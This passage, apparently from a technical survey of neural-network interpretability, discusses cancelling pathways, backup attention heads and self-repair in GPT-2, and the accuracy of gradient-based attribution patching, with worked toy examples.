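Pathway contributions are less straightforward when signals multiply. Liu and colleagues use a toy network that computes d = a + b − ab. Each input has a direct pathway to d and another through a middle neuron c, which supplies the product. They compare contribution with two forms of path patching, both with a baseline of 0. One removes a single pathway from the intact network, and the other keeps a single pathway after removing all the rest. For a = −1 and b = 2, where the output is 3, their formulas give these values:

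| Pathway | Contribution | Effect of removing only this one | Effect of keeping only this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a → c → d | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b → c → d | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The product requires both inputs, so removing either pathway through c removes all of it. The third column therefore includes it twice, and the last column omits it. Path contribution splits it equally between the two pathways, which here matches the average over all combinations of patched pathways (the Shapley value). Liu and colleagues note that the two methods may differ in other networks.

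The input a has a net contribution of −1 + 1 = 0, so a method that scores only inputs would miss both of its pathways. Ablating a by setting it to 0 still lowers the output from 3 to 2, because this removes the whole product and not just the half that the formula assigns to a.

### Silent neurons in trained networks

Active neurons often contribute little in trained networks too. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues calculated the contributions of hidden channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) in the image classifier ResNet-50. In the layers they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly for an answer at some places in an image tended to contribute strongly against it at others,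 but this link weakened in later layers.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild data from a few active parts, to find sets of channels that contribute together. Ablating 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two sets most associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, this method needed fewer ablations than choosing channels by their activations. The results were weaker for transformers that classify images. The analysis of sets also used only positive contributions, so it wasn't designed to find channels that oppose each other.

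A channel's contribution is still a net figure, so a small contribution may mean that the pathways beyond the channel are weak, or that they are strong but cancel out. Liu and colleagues investigated this in a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had three hidden layers of 128 neurons each and one output logit for each digit. They looked in the first layer for a neuron that was often active and usually mattered to the correct answer, but whose activation poorly predicted its contribution.

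They call the neuron they chose "silent". On images of other digits, it consistently lowers the logit for 3. On images of 3, it is active but contributes almost nothing to that logit, because its 16,384 downstream pathways are strong but oppose each other. Their positive and negative totals are similar in size to those in cases where the neuron clearly raises the logit for 9 or lowers the logit for 8. Some second-layer neurons show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost no net effect but large opposing pathways through the third layer, while others have only weak pathways.

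A neuron selected for looking silent can't show how common cancellation is, so Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation for every first-layer neuron and every combination of digit and logit. Cancellation factors were about three times as large when the researchers counted complete pathways as when they counted only the connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three different random starting points gave nearly the same distribution of factors. The size of the increase was an open question, but some increase was inevitable because splitting a number into finer parts can never reduce the gross total. A cancellation factor therefore can't be interpreted unless the researcher states the level of detail.

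Interventions on the same network support the calculated totals. When Liu and colleagues patched all of the silent neuron's positive pathways at once, the output changed by about their total contribution. The same was true of the negative pathways, for all 100 combinations of digit and logit.

Their other main example is a model of the mouse retina, fitted to recordings from 36 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The model has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, so 16 × 16 = 256 pathways lead to each cell when the neurons in each channel are grouped. The median cancellation factor was 6.2, ranging from 2.7 to 12.8, and negative pathways supplied 45 per cent of the gross contribution. In the cell they examined most closely, the negative pathways became active just as the positive ones peaked. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that inhibition shapes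 the burst of firing and does not simply suppress the cell constantly. The model's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, partly because the recordings were noisy, so these figures are better evidence about the model than about the retina.

To find the strongest pathways without listing them all, Liu and colleagues build pathways one neuron at a time. They calculate the most that each partial pathway could contribute once completed, and always extend the one with the highest maximum. When a finished pathway contributes more than any other remaining pathway could, it must be the strongest one left. On a laptop, the search took 11 minutes to find the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ pathways in a 12-layer network. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, had used a greedy search, which adds the most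 influential component at each step and can miss strong pathways that begin weakly.

An explanation that includes only the strongest pathways can still be long. In the digit network, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the pathways account for half of the output, whereas it takes nearly 10 per cent of the neurons in a layer to do the same. But the network has 1.6 billion pathways, so 0.1 per cent of them is 1.6 million, while 10 per cent of a layer is about 13 neurons.

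### Whether cancelled pathways do any work

Suppose the two branches from m cancel on every possible input. Then no intervention on m alone can change y, so by Woodward's test m is not a cause of the output. Yet h1 and h2 are both causes, because changing either one while the other stays fixed changes y. Signals also pass along both branches, which is what a process theorist would look for.

Whether an explanation needs to mention the branches depends on what it is explaining. An explanation of why y is 1 and not −2 has to mention that h1 offsets h2, but the direct pathway fully explains why y always equals x, since deleting the other two would not change any output. Each branch contributes, in the sense of the first section, but the pair has no role in the behaviour. A researcher could reasonably treat h1 and h2 as one component that always supplies 0, which would reduce the cancellation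 factor from 7 to 1. Combining the contraceptive pill's two routes in this way would be a mistake, because they affect different women.

Pathways can also cancel on only some inputs. Suppose that h2 can't rise above 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network still computes y = x, and ablating m still changes nothing. But on x = 2 the output is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5. The pair now functions to respond when the input exceeds 1, and cancelling on smaller inputs is part of that function. A researcher who tests only small inputs will wrongly conclude that m is irrelevant. Patching the value of m from x = 2 into the run on x = 1 corrects the mistake, because it raises the output from 1 to 4. When the pathways cancel on every input, the same patch has no effect.

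The retina relies on this kind of cancellation to detect edges. As Liu and colleagues recount, even where an image is uniform, neurons excite the cells that respond to light, but inhibition through parallel pathways cancels the excitation. At an edge, the two no longer balance. Someone who tested the retina only with uniform images would find that the excitation and inhibition had no net effect, and would miss their role in detecting edges.

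Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, offers a general way to look for such conditions. In one of his examples, a city improves its roads, which encourages people to drive faster, and then hires just enough police to prevent any rise in deaths. The cancellation is not a coincidence, because the city's decision coordinates the two effects. When the causal model includes that decision as a variable, deaths depend on the road improvements again, provided that the city could have hired a different number of officers. Training can likewise coordinate opposing effects in a neural network, so researchers can test whether those effects still cancel on new inputs, at earlier stages of training or after an edit.

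Weinberger (2023) has since argued, in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, that many self-regulating systems work by feedback and not by balancing two fixed pathways. Weinberger models a governor, which regulates an engine's speed as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. Training resembles a governor in that it repeatedly corrects the network's errors. A single forward pass through a layered network has no feedback loop, so any cancellation there has to come from separate pathways.

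Recording even permanent cancellation is useful in practice because researchers may edit the network. If someone removes h2 to make the network smaller, the output on x = 1 rises from 1 to 4, and m, which had seemed irrelevant, now accounts for 3 of it. An explanation that left out the cancelled pair would correctly describe the original network's behaviour but would not predict this change.

Effects can also cancel across inputs without any opposing pathways. *When Dependence Disappears* gives the example of predators that suppress the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological cycle, while in another phase a fall in predator numbers lets the prey recover. Averaged over both phases, predators and prey growth may look almost independent. Effects can cancel in the same way in any average of gradients, including an averaged Jacobian. In the survey of the digit network, Liu and colleagues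 averaged each contribution over a class of images before adding up the positive and negative parts, so a pathway that helps on half of the images and hurts on the other half hardly counts towards the gross total.

### What path contribution leaves open

Every pathway's contribution depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues recalculated the silent neuron's pathways with black, grey, white and average images as the baseline. The positive and negative totals changed little, and the lists of strongest pathways mostly overlapped. On a few images, however, almost every pathway changed sign, because the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on two of the baselines. In the retina model, replacing the average image with a grey screen raised the median cancellation factor from 6.2 to 8.2. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods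 and conclude that all of them make assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline along with the scores.

The straight-line path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it receives all the credit. If the inputs instead change one at a time and the scores are averaged over both orders, each input receives half. They describe preferring one answer to the other as somewhat subjective. Both answers satisfy completeness, so exact sums don't show which one describes the mechanism.

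Sarpong and Commey also warn that gradient-based scores are associations and become causal only under further assumptions, whereas Liu and colleagues call gradients inherently causal. The two claims are about different things. Because a medical model's equations are known, its gradient shows what would happen to the output if someone slightly changed the blood pressure input, but not what would happen to a patient whose blood pressure changed. Liu and colleagues are therefore right about the network, though only for very small changes at each point on the line.

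Most points on that line are artificial inputs, such as half-darkened photographs, so path contribution is a weaker guide to what happened on the real input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on both the baseline and the real input but rises to 1 in between. If the output responds to the neuron at a rate of 2 while it rises and 1 while it falls, the neuron receives a contribution of 2 − 1 = 1, even though it was inactive on the real input. Researchers can guard against this by checking the activations along a pathway and patching that pathway.

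The method remains largely untested on language models. Liu and colleagues applied it to attention heads in a transformer that classifies images. Pathways through heads in two layers had positive and negative totals of similar size, in a pattern that varied from image to image, and they do not claim to know what the pattern means. One obstacle is that a head's output depends on both where it attends and what information it takes from there, and a contribution calculated for the whole head combines the two. The other is memory. The 12-layer search needed 80 gigabytes at its peak, and storing the Jacobian between just two layers of the smallest GPT-2, neuron by neuron, would take 2.5 terabytes.

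## Pathways that back each other up: attention heads that take over after an ablation

Like cancelling pathways, redundancy can make an active component look idle. When several components can each produce the behaviour, removing one changes little. Two small networks show different ways this happens.

The capped network, y = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, is the simplest version of Mueller's levelled-off neurons. As before, removing either part changes nothing, removing both lowers the output to 0, and the gradient with respect to each part is 0. (The softmax function, which transformers use to turn scores into probabilities, flattens out in a similar way.)

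The backup network computes y = a + b, where b = max(0, 1 − a), so b makes up the difference when a is below 1. When an input sets a to 1, b is 0 and y is 1. If an experimenter then sets a to 0, b rises to 1 and y stays the same, so the total effect of a is 0. If the experimenter also holds b at its original value of 0, y falls to 0, so the direct effect of a is 1.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a total among the components that jointly produce it. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time, recording how much the output rises at each step. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

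φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of components restored before i, and v(S) is the output when only the components in S are intact. In the capped network, whichever part comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives ½. The values always add up to the effect of ablating everything. The drawback is the cost, because an exact calculation needs the output for every possible subset. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 144 attention heads and therefore about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers can only estimate the values from a sample.

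| Measure | Capped network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of removing a | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of removing b | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of a and b | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Direct effect of a | 0 | 1 |
| Direct effect of b | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value shows that both parts matter, which ablating each one alone does not. But it gives b half the credit even in the backup network, where b is 0 and adds nothing to the output. This is unavoidable because the Shapley value is calculated entirely from ablation results, which are the same for both networks. The two networks correspond to the philosophers' cases of simultaneous rocks and a spare rock. A researcher can tell the networks apart only by reading b's activation on the intact run or by measuring a's direct effect.

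### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known backup heads in a language model while tracing how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, work they reported in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They tested it on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of them, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

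Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the contribution it made on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. Three heads near the end of the model contributed most to the correct answer. These "name movers" attend mainly to the correct name and copy it. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

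The name movers copy the correct name because four earlier heads steer their attention away from the repeated one. Those four receive information from still earlier heads, which detect that a name has occurred before and pass on where it occurred. The whole circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes.

If this explanation is right and the model relies on repetition, it should make more mistakes when *both* names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

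They then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their activations with averages over sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, other heads had become the main direct contributors. They selected eight that did not already belong to another class and whose effect exceeded 2 per cent, a threshold they call arbitrary. They named these heads backup name movers.

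In the intact model, four of the eight heads attend and write much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to the repeated name.

Two further heads, called "negative name movers", attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the penalty for confident mistakes during training. After the ablation, one of these heads lowered the logit less and the other began to raise it. Some of the recovery therefore came from this change rather than from other heads taking over the copying.

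A circuit faithfulness score gives no warning that backups are missing. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which missed by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness requirement. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of components in the circuit, then

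|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. In the capped network, a circuit containing only a gives the correct output of 1. But if a is removed from both, the circuit gives 0 while the model still gives 1.

Nobody can test every subset of 26 heads at every token position where they act. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, produced only small discrepancies for the full circuit. A search for the worst sets found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so even the circuit that includes the backups is incomplete by this standard.

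### How much of the loss later components make up

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout is not required. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

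In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer caused a single later attention layer to contribute much more, while the others barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that supported that answer is ablated. At middle layers, the two responses made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution to the logit. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs, so the 70 per cent does not measure how much backup components take over.

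Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The standard measure counts the 0.7x difference as self-repair, although no component has taken over the removed component's function.

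Both responses are forms of self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by subtracting the change in the ablated head's direct effect from the change in the correct token's logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

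"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports ablations of individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. In Pythia-1B, for example, the results were averaged over 1 million tokens. When many of the heads in later layers were ablated, the components after them made up for part of the missing contribution on average, which is called self-repair. The amount varied greatly. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction.

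Some of the repair comes from the model's final normalisation step, which involves no attention head or MLP. Before the model produces its logits, this step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating the head shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. On the tokens where one head of a small Pythia model mattered most, resample ablation had this effect 91 per cent of the time and zero ablation had it every time.

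Rushing and Nanda estimate the effect of normalisation at around 30 per cent, but describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another. They also capped extreme values to get a usable average. The figure shows that normalisation matters but is too rough to use as a correction.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the ablated head. Which neurons were involved varied with the prompt. For one head, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation.

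They also argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring importance. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely makes them look unimportant. This is reasonable on average, but removing all three name movers, the largest direct contributors to their task, reduced performance by only 5 per cent.

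### Recruitment or weaker opposition

Two studies from 2026 re-examine the indirect-object heads and explain them differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backup heads that become active when the name movers fail. On its prompts, ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference by 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

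The backup response depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched for other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became after the removal. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time when they removed the name movers, but only 40 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when they removed the matched sets. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for an image model, where compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed and not just on the size of the disturbance.

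Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already respond to the important one in the intact model, so an ablation only changes what they respond to and doesn't need to recruit anything. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict on a true-or-false statement. They then gradually changed the signal in those neurons from its value on the original statement to its value on a matched statement with the opposite verdict.

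As the signal weakens, a component that switches on only when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise suddenly, while one that always responds to the signal should change steadily. Ahmad and colleagues found mostly steady change. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and in 52 the slope was negative, meaning the unit supported the correct verdict more as the main signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths well. Of the ten indirect-object heads that their intervention could reach in GPT-2 small, seven followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

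Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights and conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. Their results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on the one task they studied in detail. But a negative slope does not establish opposition. In the backup network, b = 1 − a for every a between 0 and 1, a straight line with a negative slope, yet b is 0 in the intact network and opposes nothing. To show opposition, a researcher also has to find that the component's contribution is negative before any ablation.

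Many of the units in the true-or-false task opposed the correct verdict in the intact model. One neuron in Gemma, for example, lowered the correct verdict's lead by 2.1. The evidence suggests the opposite for the indirect-object backups, because Gong and colleagues found that together they contributed 0.57 *towards* the correct name in the intact model. These heads seem to contribute a little in the intact model and more when the name movers contribute less. Weakened opposition is a much better explanation for the negative name movers than for these backups.

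Components also often oppose each other when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote part of it back, especially early in the model. This resembles self-repair, but they caution that it may have a separate cause. It cannot explain the indirect-object backup heads, because GPT-2, where those heads were found, is one of the two families without the pattern.

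Researchers don't yet know why training produces backups that the model never needs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can then reduce the same error, and the first to do so leaves less for the others to correct.

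Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, but that the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports strong compensation when five induction heads are ablated in GPT-2 medium and large, so that exception may depend on the model.

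### Whether a backup belongs to the mechanism

One explanation of how the intact backup network produced its output of 1 leaves out b, because b contributed nothing to that output. Component b also fails the third of Craver and colleagues' experiments, because it stayed inactive. McGrath and colleagues suggest using Halpern's theory of actual causation to decide which component is responsible. Under that theory, a is a cause because the output depends on a when b is held at its actual value of 0.

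The other answer includes b, because an explanation should also cover what the network would do if something changed. Wang and colleagues take this view, counting the eight backups among the 26 heads and requiring the circuit to match the model under further ablations. A head may also be a backup only on particular prompts. Rushing and Nanda observed that in more general text, heads labelled as backups sometimes move names without any ablation. It would be correct to exclude such a head from the explanation of one task, but wrong to describe it as merely a backup in the model as a whole.

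Whether an explanation should include backups depends on its purpose. To explain one output, a researcher should include only the components that contributed to it, which excludes a dormant backup. To predict the result of an edit, or to remove a behaviour reliably, the researcher needs the backups too. The indirect-object heads are an easier case than the backup network because, as a group, they contribute on ordinary prompts. They therefore belong in both explanations, though with a minor role in the first. To find out whether a head contributed before an ablation, the researcher has to measure it on the intact run, since its behaviour after the ablation can't show this.

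### Methods that look for the fewest components

Many methods search for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's output. In the capped network, either a or b alone reproduces it, so the smallest set includes only one of them. Which one a method keeps may depend on arbitrary details of the search, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite redundant pathways as one reason repeated searches return different circuits.

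Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, raise the problem for parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weight matrices into simple parts and aims to explain each input with as few active parts as possible. As a check, an adversarial procedure ablates the supposedly inactive parts in whatever way most damages the output. But this check doesn't protect against redundancy. If the method keeps a and treats b as inactive, the capped network's output remains 1 however much of b the procedure removes.

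The risk is greater in their targeted version, which decomposes only the parts that process a chosen kind of input and puts everything else into one undivided remainder. A redundant part can go unnoticed in that remainder, and someone who used the result to delete a fact from the model would then leave a working copy behind.

To test for this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model with two attention layers to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training they randomly dropped each layer's contribution 40 per cent of the time, but never both at once, so that both layers learned to copy. The final projection, which came after the attention layers, had no backup.

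They reasoned that if a recovered part has a hidden equivalent, ablating that part should do little damage in the full model but much more in a reduced model containing only the recovered parts. Many attention parts in the toy model showed this pattern, so the decomposition had missed their equivalents.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied the test to two decompositions of language models. They found no sign of missing parts in the first, which covered two memorised completions in Python code. In the second, which covered code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, they found preliminary evidence that some redundant parts were missing. The test works only when the hidden equivalent makes up for nearly all of the loss and the damage to the reduced model is clearly measurable. Few parts meet both conditions, so finding no missing parts is weak evidence that a decomposition is complete.

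### Joint ablation, direct effects and freezing

The most obvious remedy is to ablate components together, which exposes both parts of the capped network and of the backup network. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and even testing every set of three would never remove the three name movers and their eight backups together.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a set of components the researcher already suspects. They measure each remaining head's effect with that set intact and again with it removed, then rank the heads by the increase. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations. They also prove that the second measurement is necessary, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. No score based on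 only those three quantities can distinguish them.

The method did well on the indirect-object backups, but its results were weaker elsewhere. On four kinds of mechanism in GPT-2 small, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, though the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads it selected always improved a circuit more than random heads did, but they improved it more than the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

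How much redundancy a researcher finds also depends on what they measure. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the answer on some examples, and in 85.5 per cent of those cases ablating any one of those heads alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 per cent. Ablating single heads still shifted the logits by 0.2 to 1.7, so measuring logits instead of final answers would have shown that each head contributed.

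Measuring direct effects is another way to avoid self-repair, because later components cannot respond. *HydraHead* (2026), which uses head importance to decide which heads to keep in a more efficient model, measures some direct effects by holding all later attention outputs fixed. It also warns that ablating heads one by one underestimates the importance of heads that have backups, so it relies more on the selected group than on the ranking within it.

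Direct effects can also mislead. In the capped network, both parts have zero direct effect because the cap comes after the sum. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that steer the name movers' attention act through other heads, so a measure of direct effect on the logits would largely miss them. A component can also have a large direct effect that a later component always mostly cancels, as in Rushing and Nanda's example of a contribution of x that leaves a net 0.3x.

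A researcher can also ablate a component and freeze only selected later ones at their original values. Any further drop in performance shows how much those later components were compensating for the ablation. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because the unfrozen components adjusted in response.

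Freezing the normalisation factor as well removes the amplification that Rushing and Nanda described, and it raised the accuracy of Gong and colleagues' ranking from 94 to 98 per cent. But the frozen activations come from a run in which the name movers were working, while the rest of the network runs with them ablated. Ordinary prompts may never produce that combination.

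## Gradients used as estimates of ablation effects

Every patch or ablation needs its own forward pass, so even testing components one at a time is slow. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, and patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. To average over many prompts, a researcher has to repeat all the passes for each one.

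### One backward pass for every patch

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects from a single gradient calculation. Let M(a) be a score for the model's output, such as the difference between two logits, as a function of one activation a. Patching changes a to a + δ and leaves the rest of the run free to respond, so its true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point using its derivatives there:

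M(a + δ) = M(a) + M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + …

Dropping every term after the first-derivative term gives the attribution-patching estimate, M′(a) × δ. When the activation is a vector, the researcher multiplies the gradient for each component by that component's change and adds the products. The estimate is exact if M is linear between the two values.

The method saves computation because backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, finds the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Two forward passes supply the activations on the two prompts. Estimating the effect of each patch then takes only a few multiplications. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times.

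Nanda intended the method for exploration, to suggest which components to patch exactly. Researchers now also build circuits directly from the estimates. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimates to the edges between components and reported better results than existing automated searches. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering changes a model's refusals, uses a variant based on integrated gradients because direct patching across a dataset would be too slow.

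Researchers can at least check these estimates against exact patches. Image researchers often judged by eye the saliency maps that highlight influential pixels, until *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some maps depended on neither the model nor its training data. However, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) notes that some methods that failed those checks pass a reformulated version.

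### A curve and a plateau

If M(a) = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2 and the change in a is 2, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The estimate is too small because the slope increases between 1 and 3. The second derivative is 2, so the next term in the Taylor series is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is exactly the amount missing from the estimate.

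Sundararajan and colleagues use the function M(a) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a), which levels off at a = 1. Moving a from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the function is flat around a = 2, so all its derivatives there are 0. The first- and second-order estimates are therefore both 0, and adding higher-order terms would not change them.

Smaller steps make the estimate more accurate. Suppose the researcher moves a in five steps of −0.4 and recalculates the slope at the start of each. The slope is 0 at 2, 1.6 and 1.2, and 1 at 0.8 and 0.4, so the estimate is 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. It misses the remaining 0.2 of the decrease because the step from 1.2 to 0.8 crosses the corner but uses the slope of the flat part.

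Reversing the patch produces an overestimate instead. Moving a from 0 to 2 has a true effect of 1, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful than underestimates. A researcher who checks the highest scores with exact patches will soon discover an overestimate, but has no reason to patch a component that scored 0.

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They were accurate for the outputs of attention heads but inaccurate for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. The model's normalisation steps explain part of this. They divide the stream by its length, so a tiny change along the stream's own direction has no effect on the normalised output. A single head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so its estimate loses little accuracy. Replacing the entire stream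 is a large change, partly along that direction, so the estimate can fail even near the last layer, where Nanda had expected it to be almost perfect.

### False negatives in attention

An attention head compares a query from the current token position with a key from each position it can attend to. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each position.

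Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching missed important components in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. One was saturated attention. If a head already gives one position nearly all its weight, the attention weights are again on a plateau, where slightly changing a key barely alters them, even though swapping in the key from another prompt might redirect the attention completely. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only to estimate the later effects. For all the queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

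The other reason was cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 10, the direct effect alone.

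They highlight three neurons that this procedure, GradDrop, recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varied from prompt to prompt.

GradDrop changes what the score measures. Consider the neuron m from the section on cancellation, which drives two neurons, h1 and h2, with exactly opposite effects. If h1 and h2 are in the same layer, blocking that layer removes both effects and m still scores 0. If they are in different layers, blocking either layer leaves the other neuron's effect uncancelled, and m gets a high score although patching it changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues check high scores with exact patches, so they would dismiss m as a false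 positive even though it drives two active pathways.

They combined both remedies in AtP\*. In most settings, it found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried. They also patched random subsets of the low-scoring components to calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the method missed. The bound assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive, which is false for redundant components.

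Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identified a different problem with softmax. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If an experimenter removes the score for either of the first two positions, softmax moves its weight to the other one and the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0. The gradient for the score at position j is

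sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

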